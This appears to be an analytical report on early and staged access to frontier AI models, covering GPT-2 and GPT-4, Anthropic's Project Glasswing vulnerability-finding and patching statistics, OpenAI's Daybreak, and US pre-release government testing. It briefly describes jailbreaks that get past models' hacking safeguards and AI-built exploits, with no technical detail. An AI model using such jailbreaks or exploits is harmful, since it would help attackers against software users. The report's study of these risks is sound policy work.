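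Companies building products used the time more practically. Sal Khan, who runs the education nonprofit Khan Academy, told Fortune (2023) that he realised in his first weekend with GPT-4 that students could use it to cheat. By March, Khan Academy had built Khanmigo, a tutor based on the model, with several safeguards against cheating and controls for teachers. It had worked with OpenAI for six months, according to Piedmont Exedra's *AI in school* (2023). Khan's team also noticed that the model was bad at mathematics. When they told OpenAI, its engineers found badly labelled mathematics in the training data and fixed it, Gizmodo reported.

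The language-learning company Duolingo used GPT-4 to build a conversation partner and a tool that explains learners' mistakes, and offered both in a new paid subscription, according to Fast Company Middle East. The bank Morgan Stanley built a chatbot that searches its internal documents, and the payments company Stripe used GPT-4 to help detect fraud, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces multimodal GPT-4 promising “human-level performance”*. Microsoft put an early version into its Bing search engine five weeks before the launch. Users of the new Bing were therefore using GPT-4 without being told, whereas the public knew about o3 before it could use it.

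Axios' *OpenAI releases major new chatbot engine* (2023) lists one public body among the early customers, the government of Iceland. It was using GPT-4 to help preserve the Icelandic language, according to iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Set to Power Duolingo Max, Khan Academy*. Like Duolingo's, this was a partner's project, and it did not require Iceland to plan for what its citizens or criminals might do with the model. OpenAI's account of the testing mentions no school authority, bank supervisor or cybersecurity agency. Education experts took part, but as individuals, and a school district would have learned nothing from their work until March.

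### ChatGPT arrived in between

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while GPT-4 was still secret. ChatGPT ran on an older and weaker model, but it was a free website that anyone could use. Schools and employers had no warning, and teachers found out about it at the same time as their students, in the middle of the school year.

Khan had by then spent about three months with a stronger model and had seen the cheating problem at once. But he was under a non-disclosure agreement, according to notes on his interview in Moonshots' *AI & GPT-4 Revolutionize Education With Sal Khan* (2023). Khan Academy could use its early access to prepare its own product, but not to warn its students' schools. If OpenAI had let partners share a general warning that essay-writing AI was coming, schools could have had up to three months to think about homework and exams, at little commercial cost to OpenAI.

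ChatGPT's release then gave schools a warning of GPT-4. They had 104 days between the two releases to try the weaker system and plan for a better one, which was more useful notice than any OpenAI gave them privately.

OpenAI also worried about how a launch would affect its rivals. It asked forecasters with good track records how the way it released GPT-4 would affect the race between AI companies. They predicted that delaying the release another six months and launching more quietly would each slow the race. OpenAI released the model in March anyway, and noted that it had learned from recent launches how little a quiet announcement helps when a new capability is easy to use. It did not name the launches, but ChatGPT fits the description.

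### Whether the delays were publicity

Many people dismissed the GPT-2 delay as what Clark calls "weird marketing for a trinket", and they had some grounds. OpenAI published hand-picked samples beside a list of alarming uses, and Clark concedes that it did not run enough experiments to support each one. He says the study of fake news was helpful, but that the company had no experiment behind its warning about impersonation. The predicted misuses did eventually happen, mostly with much better models released far later. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use, which was mass-producing low-grade web pages for money.

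Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's concern was real. Almost a year before announcing GPT-2, it had predicted in its charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published. It said from the start that it was unsure it was making the right decision. It let independent researchers study the full model, published findings that reflected poorly on it, such as the weakness of its own detector, and eventually released the full model for free. Some outsiders also thought the danger was real. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. Clark is not a neutral witness, but his later account is unflattering to himself. He describes colleagues who were obsessed with the technology and misjudged how soon it would matter.

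Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI said almost nothing publicly about GPT-4 in the seven months before its release, which is a poor way to attract attention. But the partners' products made the launch more impressive, and Khanmigo was one of the few large projects that OpenAI promoted with it. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. It probably delayed both models because of the risks, but it also benefited from the attention.

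### What would have happened without the delay

It is hard to tell whether either delay was useful, however sincere the motive, because nobody can observe the same institutions facing the same model without a wait. GPT-2 comes closest to allowing a test, because anyone could download the full model after November 2019. If the delay had been preventing widespread misuse, misuse should have risen after that. Clark's account suggests that it did not, and that misuse became common only when models were better and had simple interfaces such as ChatGPT's. GPT-2's weakness is therefore a better explanation than OpenAI's caution for why there was little misuse in the nine months before the full release.

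With GPT-4, the order of events and Khan's words make it likely that early access helped Khan Academy prepare. But OpenAI chose partners that wanted to build something and had the engineers to do it, so they might have moved nearly as fast if they had started in March. Preparing in private also didn't teach them everything they needed to know. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan writes that the tutor could not just sit beside the lessons and had to become part of students' practice, which his organisation learned after students had started using it.

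A fairer test would compare how long similar organisations took to finish the same work when some got access in August and others in March. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board, instead of the developer, choose who gets early access, partly so that testers need not fear losing it if they report something unflattering. If such a board had more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery, and those not chosen would form the comparison group that both cases lack.

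## What defenders did with early access to Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic gave organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model, whereas GPT-4's early partners had mostly built products. The Mythos partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75. By November, the maintainers had repaired about one in eight of all the flaws Anthropic had reported.

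Anthropic's staff started using the model on 24 February. The company also began scanning open-source software that month, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). It announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. The launch page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners' head start began several weeks before the announcement, when they started using the model.

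Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements before getting access.

### Why the same skill helps attackers and defenders

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the owner did not intend, such as read private files. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a code change that removes it. Attackers and defenders both start by finding the vulnerability. To convince a program's maintainers that a vulnerability is real, a researcher usually sends them a test that triggers it, and an attacker could develop the same test into an exploit.

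Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. The model also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have fixed both flaws.

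Once a flaw is found, defenders have a harder job than attackers. Cloudflare, a company that runs and protects websites, points out that an attacker needs only one opening, while a security team has to find and close them all without breaking the surrounding code. Users then have to install the patch. Defenders do have some advantages, because they can change their own code and add layers of protection so that one flaw is not enough to get in.

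The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term. It warned in April that companies' patching routines were not built to handle so many patches, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

### From suspected flaws to repairs

Anthropic published its first detailed results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, then tried to reproduce some of the flaws the model had rated most serious.

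| Stage, as of 22 May | Flaws | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, at any severity | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% |
| Valid | 1,587 | 91% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but only 62% of the cases that people checked were as serious as it had said. Anthropic applied that percentage to all 6,202 cases and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones. If the reviewers started with the most convincing cases, the true number is lower.

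Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 flaws that it counted as high or critical severity. These included 175 that it had reported without a human check, relying on the model's own rating. Anthropic knew of another 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%. Those 75 were 1.2% of the 6,202 flaws that the model rated as serious, but maintainers had not been told about most of the 6,202.

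### Why repairs fell behind

Finding a flaw had become easy, but people still had to check it, report it, and write and test a patch. Maintainers can take hours or days to evaluate each report, according to CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), written for the volunteers and companies behind open-source software. They were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written reports, many describing flaws that did not exist. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

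Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. If this average covers only finished patches, it is probably too low, because the slowest repairs were still under way. Even two weeks per patch can cause long delays when reports arrive together. A volunteer who received ten serious reports on the same day and fixed them one at a time, at two weeks each, would finish the last after 20 weeks.

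That delay matters because maintainers work to a deadline. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. The software industry usually allows 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. The deadline pressures slow maintainers. Publication lets users protect themselves, but it also reveals any unfixed flaw to attackers.

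The volunteer in the example would repair six of the ten flaws within 90 days. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic plans to allow only 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, under its policy *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The volunteer would then repair two in time. Anthropic may grant another 14 days to maintainers who are making progress, and it promises to try to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project large numbers of reports. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar models would soon find the same flaws, but volunteers would still have the same amount of time each day to make repairs.

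AI can write patches and find flaws, which should help defenders. But when Cloudflare let an AI coding assistant fix bugs in its code, some of the patches fixed the original flaw and quietly broke something else, so someone who knows the code still has to review each change.

This is especially hard for open-source projects because many critical ones have only a few unpaid maintainers, or none. A company that finds a flaw in a commercial product can ask the seller to fix it, but with open source there may be "no one you can call", as Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat put it in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). He estimated that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw in their own systems. Red Hat sells help with this problem, so it has an interest in stressing it, but systems do remain vulnerable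 until a patch is installed.

Several companies responded by paying for more people. In March, before Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic and six other technology companies funded $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers deal with reports, according to the Atlantic Council. In May, Red Hat and IBM announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and supply tested patches, and the security company Chainguard committed 100 engineers. On 25 June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, launched Akrites, a shared response team for open-source projects, *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported. These efforts could shorten adaptation time, but the money and staff figures are commitments and don't measure how many flaws have been repaired.

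### Patches completed by November

Anthropic explained the low count in May partly by timing, since most maintainers were still within the 90 days. It also said it was probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Comparing figures from May and November can help show how much the timing mattered. These figures cover flaws of every severity, so they are larger than the 530 and 75 above. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's latest dashboard (2026), which also counts flaws that other Claude models found.

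| Flaws of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled but stayed low. The 90-day window can explain only part of the shortfall, because by 2 November maintainers had known about the 1,596 flaws in the May count for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, 61% of the group would still have had no patch. Some of the early reports may have been duplicates, which Anthropic has since stopped counting, and Anthropic may still be missing unannounced patches.

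Between the two dates, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by 3,491 and its count of patches rose by 532. Maintainers received between six and seven new reports for every patch they completed. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the remaining 4,458 flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. They will probably decide that many are not worth fixing.

Checking also remained slow. On 8 October, Anthropic said that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic has increasingly let maintainers do the checking. By November it had sent them 3,225 reports, nearly two-thirds of the total, without an outside firm's review. Many maintainers had asked for this, which gets them the information sooner but also leaves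 them to sort the real flaws from the false ones.

Outsiders can check only some of Anthropic's figures. For each flaw, the company posts a hash in a public ledger. The hash is a string of characters computed from the flaw's description. It doesn't reveal the description, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm that it has not changed. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, compared the ledger with the dashboard. For September, he counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421. In November, he counted 217, while the dashboard showed 629.

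Timing may explain some of this difference, because Anthropic names a flaw in the ledger only after its disclosure window closes. Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when the article appeared. Garrity also stresses that less than 1% of all suspected flaws have a fix. That figure makes maintainers look slower than they are, because Anthropic had not told them about most of the flaws.

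### How serious the flaws were

Maintainers often rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's figure of 94.2% for flaws that reviewers confirmed as real includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

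Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The patches are good for users of those programs, but if other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting for review, attackers could have found them too.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first scan of curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and game consoles. On 6 May, curl's lead developer received a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of work, his team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few mistakes.

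Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl. He still urged every project to use AI tools. Curl was also a difficult test for Mythos because people had examined its code unusually closely and earlier tools had removed the easier bugs.

In November, curl received 45 more reports from a new Anthropic service that scans open-source projects. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the others did not describe bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg considered the reports good but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote, and he was thinking about leaving the service if the findings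 stayed so trivial.

### Organisations that fixed their own code

Organisations that control their own software could act faster. The best record comes from Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser. In February, Anthropic sent it a first set of bugs, which Mozilla fixed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how its engineers then built software that points a model at one file, asks it to find a bug, and has it write and run a test to prove the bug is real. They developed this system with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, and connected it to their existing process for removing duplicates, assigning repairs and shipping fixes. When Mozilla got Mythos Preview, it could simply swap in the new model.

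Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla says they worked long days.

This is good evidence of completed action, because Mozilla shipped the repairs within weeks of getting the model. It is less clear how much of the increase came from early access. Fixes had already more than doubled by March, when Mozilla was working with a public model and bugs that Anthropic had sent. They then rose by another six or seven times, but Mozilla was improving its own system as well as changing the model, and it credits both. Mythos mainly made the search faster. Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could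 not have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

Mozilla's count of 271 bugs also doesn't measure how many break-ins it prevented. Mozilla rates most bugs by how the program crashes and generally doesn't build exploits to see whether an attacker could use them. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get past Firefox's layers of protection. In some cases, Mythos tried and failed to use a line of attack that Mozilla had blocked years earlier by redesigning part of the browser.

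Cloudflare reports in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it tried the model on more than fifty of its code repositories. It found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Anthropic gives these totals in its May update and says that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total. The update does not give the total number that the partners repaired.

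Microsoft, another partner, fixed 570 flaws in its July update (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday July 2026*), up from an average of 93 a month over the year to March (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday March 2026*). Mythos may have contributed to the sixfold increase, but Bicer doesn't credit it in either report, and Microsoft could have used other models too.

Organisations without early access also patched many flaws. Anthropic released Claude Security to its business customers in late April or early May. The tool used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to scan a company's code and suggest patches, and customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks. By then, maintainers in the open-source programme had completed only 97 patches, although Anthropic had started scanning about three months earlier with a stronger model.

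Anthropic says the difference arose because companies were repairing their own code, whereas most open-source repairs depended on volunteers who first had to receive and assess a report. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic did not publish how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many companies took part. But for many organisations, a good public model and control of their own code were probably more useful than a better model whose findings someone else had to fix.

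These results also come mostly from Anthropic, which sells Claude Security and chose which partners to describe. It picked organisations with important software, many of which had large security teams, so a typical business would probably have done less with the model. There is no comparison group, but the 150 partners invited in the second round could partly serve as one. Anthropic could compare how many flaws they repaired in April and May, before they had the model, with how many the first 50 partners repaired in those months. The two groups differ in industry and size, so it would need to compare each organisation's repairs with its own record from 2025.

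### Who got access and who waited

Anthropic selected partners mainly by how many people an attack on their software could harm. For most of the organisations it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A small hospital can benefit without using the model, as long as its suppliers fix their products and it installs the updates.

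The first group given access included few organisations from power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic invited more of them in June, eight weeks after the announcement. Organisations in these sectors often run old equipment that they cannot easily switch off for an update, so they may need more notice than a software company. In IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that critical infrastructure providers find it very hard to patch their systems. She called it a "huge, open question" how much the project would help organisations with fewer resources. She also questioned whether AI companies should decide who joins partnerships like these, which governments and industry have traditionally run together.

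An invitation did not always lead to access. The Linux Foundation was supposed to arrange access for open-source projects, and Stenberg signed a contract to use Mythos on curl. Weeks passed, and he was told only that there was a hiccup. Eventually someone else who had the model ran the scan for him. He did not mind, since he had little time to experiment with it. Having someone else run the scan is probably sensible for small teams, but the delay used up about a month of curl's head start.

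At first, other organisations could not learn much from the partners either. Anthropic required partners to keep their findings confidential, and critics objected that this left smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that partners had asked for the confidentiality terms, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. In May, Anthropic began letting partners share findings, tools and advice with regulators, industry groups, maintainers and the public, as long as they gave software makers time to fix any flaws, Quartz (2026) reported. For the first month or so, a bank outside the project had to rely on what Anthropic published, but after that it could have learned from a partner's experience.

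Anthropic itself published few details. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company expected people to trust it without seeing the data. Secrecy makes sense for the details of unpatched flaws, but not for totals, such as the number of flaws each partner had repaired.

Anthropic widened access in August, 136 days after Glasswing began. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model other instructions, which makes it harder to misuse. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October it moved Glasswing members into a broader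 programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals can apply.

### OpenAI's more open approach

OpenAI gave more organisations access to its models and varied what each could do with them. Its cybersecurity initiative, Daybreak, started with three levels of access, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its normal safeguards. Defenders OpenAI had vetted could use it with fewer restrictions through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version that refuses fewer security requests.

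At first, approved organisations mostly used these models on systems they owned or had permission to test. In June, OpenAI began letting security companies build the vetted version of GPT-5.5 into products for their customers, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. A school or clinic with no security staff could then benefit from the model through a security company it already paid. Two months later, Anthropic announced a similar plan for Mythos 5.

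OpenAI also tried to deal with the shortage of people to make repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes Patch the Planet, a project with the security company Trail of Bits. More than 30 open-source projects had agreed to join, including curl and the programming language Python. Experts check each finding, then write and test a patch, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. A tested patch should be more useful to a volunteer than an unchecked report. OpenAI says it later committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

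Anthropic's narrower approach gave a stronger model to a few important organisations and almost no one else. OpenAI's approach reached smaller organisations sooner but relied more on vetting and safeguards to keep attackers out. We can't tell which led to more repairs, because OpenAI gave figures for money committed and projects enrolled, but no count of patches comparable to Anthropic's.

### How long the head start lasted

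Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was already close on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to techAU's *Anthropic advises software developers to shorten patch cycles* (2026), while OpenAI reports 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

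Attackers did not necessarily get the equivalent of Mythos that day, because the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, and reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one and turning it into an attack. In May, Mythos Preview still led on two newer benchmarks that test building exploits. It was also the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on computer networks. But its lead over public models in finding flaws was probably much shorter than 6 months, which fits Stenberg's view that other tools were nearly as good.

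Even a quick repair takes longer than 16 days to reach users. If a partner found a flaw on 7 April, the software's maintainers took the average two weeks to patch it, and a large company took another 40 days to install the patch, the company would not have been protected until 31 May. Maintainers took far longer than two weeks to patch most open-source flaws, if they patched them at all.

Safeguards can extend a head start after a model's release. Unlike Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, blocks security work that could also help attackers. Government restrictions interrupted access to both models that month. Defenders in Glasswing kept an advantage over the public for as long as Fable 5's safeguards held and no rival offered the same skill without them. An open-weight model with that skill would end the advantage. If open-weight developers trailed GPT-5.5 by their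 average of about four months, they would have matched its general ability in late August. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches at about that time.

Attackers do not seem to have made much use of the backlog in the first half of the year. In Open Source Security's *VulnCheck State of Exploitation* (2026), Garrity said that the number of published flaws had risen sharply, but the number attackers were known to have used had not grown from the year before. Early repairs may have helped, but Garrity concludes that much of the alarm was hype. Attackers may also have had no need for new flaws while so many companies had not patched old ones. His figures stop at the end of June, probably before anyone could run a comparable model without safeguards, and they exclude undetected attacks.

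## How governments used access before release

In 2026, the American and British governments both tested frontier models before public release, but there is little public evidence that an American test led an agency to fix anything. When American officials acted fast, in June, they restricted who could use the models. They could get early access through a small testing centre in the Commerce Department and, from June, through a White House process in which security agencies had the main role.

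### What the American testing centre received

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access to their models in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, as Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability alarmed officials, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. All five developers joined voluntarily, and Meta was not among them.

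Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This lets testers find out whether a model that refuses to write an attack program is able to write one. It also shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it or finding a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. CAISI's cyber team tests how well models find flaws, build exploits and automate the steps of an attack. Another team tests models' knowledge of chemistry and biology.

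CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. The total appears to include tests of models already on the market, so not all of the evaluations could have given advance warning.

CAISI did this work with very little money. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP puts the total at about $15 million by including part of a government technology loan, and estimates that CAISI needs at least $26 million. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. A larger centre with its own high-security computers would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least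 $155 million to set up, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*.

CAISI also struggles to find staff. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that people who can test these models could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI employs only American citizens, but more than half the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, according to the America First Policy Institute. At the end of September, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

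Its leadership kept changing too. In April the White House removed a new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days (Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*). The centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

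### Whether the results reached anyone who could act

CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government who can join its tests and comment on them. CAISI staff also write briefings for other agencies. A finding could therefore reach the Pentagon quickly, but a rural hospital would hear of it only if an official decided to pass it on.

NIST's May announcement gives no example of an agency that changed its software or plans because of a test. Some agencies may have done so, since the agreements allow classified testing. But outsiders can judge CAISI only by how many evaluations it has done, and that number, like the number of flaws Anthropic's partners found, is a poor measure of preparedness.

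Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre publish its research where possible. However, CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, so the restriction may have started later or excluded foreign models. There are good reasons to keep a working attack secret, but a summary of the kinds of software a model can break into would be less useful to attackers.

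Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It tested o3 before release and has also tested Mythos Preview. Transformer found that developers' system cards reported the British institute's results but none from CAISI. The institute has links to the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyberattacks, so its findings can reach hospitals and power companies more directly. However, better test results do not show that those organisations repaired their systems any sooner.

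### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June that created a second way for the government to get early access. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set it up.

The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which helps to protect civilian government networks and infrastructure, build a classified test of models' hacking ability. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides whether a model meets it after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered and, if so, can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer then choose those partners together. Participation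 is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Under the order, the 30 days end when other trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before public release. Many news reports described the period as ending with public release. GPT-5.6 reached its partners 13 days before its public release, so on that schedule the government could have had it up to 43 days before the public.

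The 30-day window is mainly for federal agencies, and its length was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. In the invented example used earlier, cutting the window from 90 days to 30 would lower the share of organisations that are ready from 50% to 21%, if all of them heard about the capability on the first day and started work at once. They would not hear that early, because the government's access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure rules.

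The order tells CISA to make security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier to get for local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities. But it provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves the funding for such help unclear. The paper also warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short.

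The benchmark measures only hacking. It would not cover a model that made biological weapons easier to build, or one that could complete a university degree, unless that model was also good at breaking into computers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It recommends that independent research centres that already do classified work, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which the order leaves out. Outside checks would take time, and 30 days is already short, but the centres could review the benchmark itself in advance without delaying any particular model.

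### June 2026 as a test of readiness

The agencies had until 1 August to design the new process, but they had to deal with two powerful models within days of the order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| 26 June | Selected partners get Mythos 5 back, and OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers |
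| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 4 August | GPT-5.6 becomes available for ordinary federal work |

On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to stop the company from giving either model to any foreign person or to anyone outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by cutting off all users, including its trusted partners.

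According to the America First Policy Institute, Lutnick acted after learning that users could jailbreak the models to get around the limits on their hacking ability. Officials also feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. Anthropic replied that the department had described only a vague risk. The National reported that the company said it had not been shown any jailbreak that had led to harm, even a narrow one that works only on some requests. At least 100 AI executives, academics and security experts wrote to the government to express concern.

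Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, said that almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the ban had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Most outsiders had much less information. If the jailbreak worked as officials feared, a short pause was reasonable, because Fable was open to the public and its safeguards were the main difference between it and Mythos. But the ban also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks and barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the models just when the company had to improve their safeguards.

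CAISI had tested the two models only days before the ban but had little influence on what followed, according to Transformer. The government therefore had access to the models through a centre in the same department that imposed the controls, but it seems to have lacked an agreed way to turn a test result into a decision, such as asking for a specific repair before launch.

Officials acted earlier with OpenAI. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of partners first and would approve access "customer by customer". Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. OpenAI had already shown the government what the model could do.

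OpenAI agreed but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It maintained that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It also accepted that a more capable model might bring unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a gradual release.

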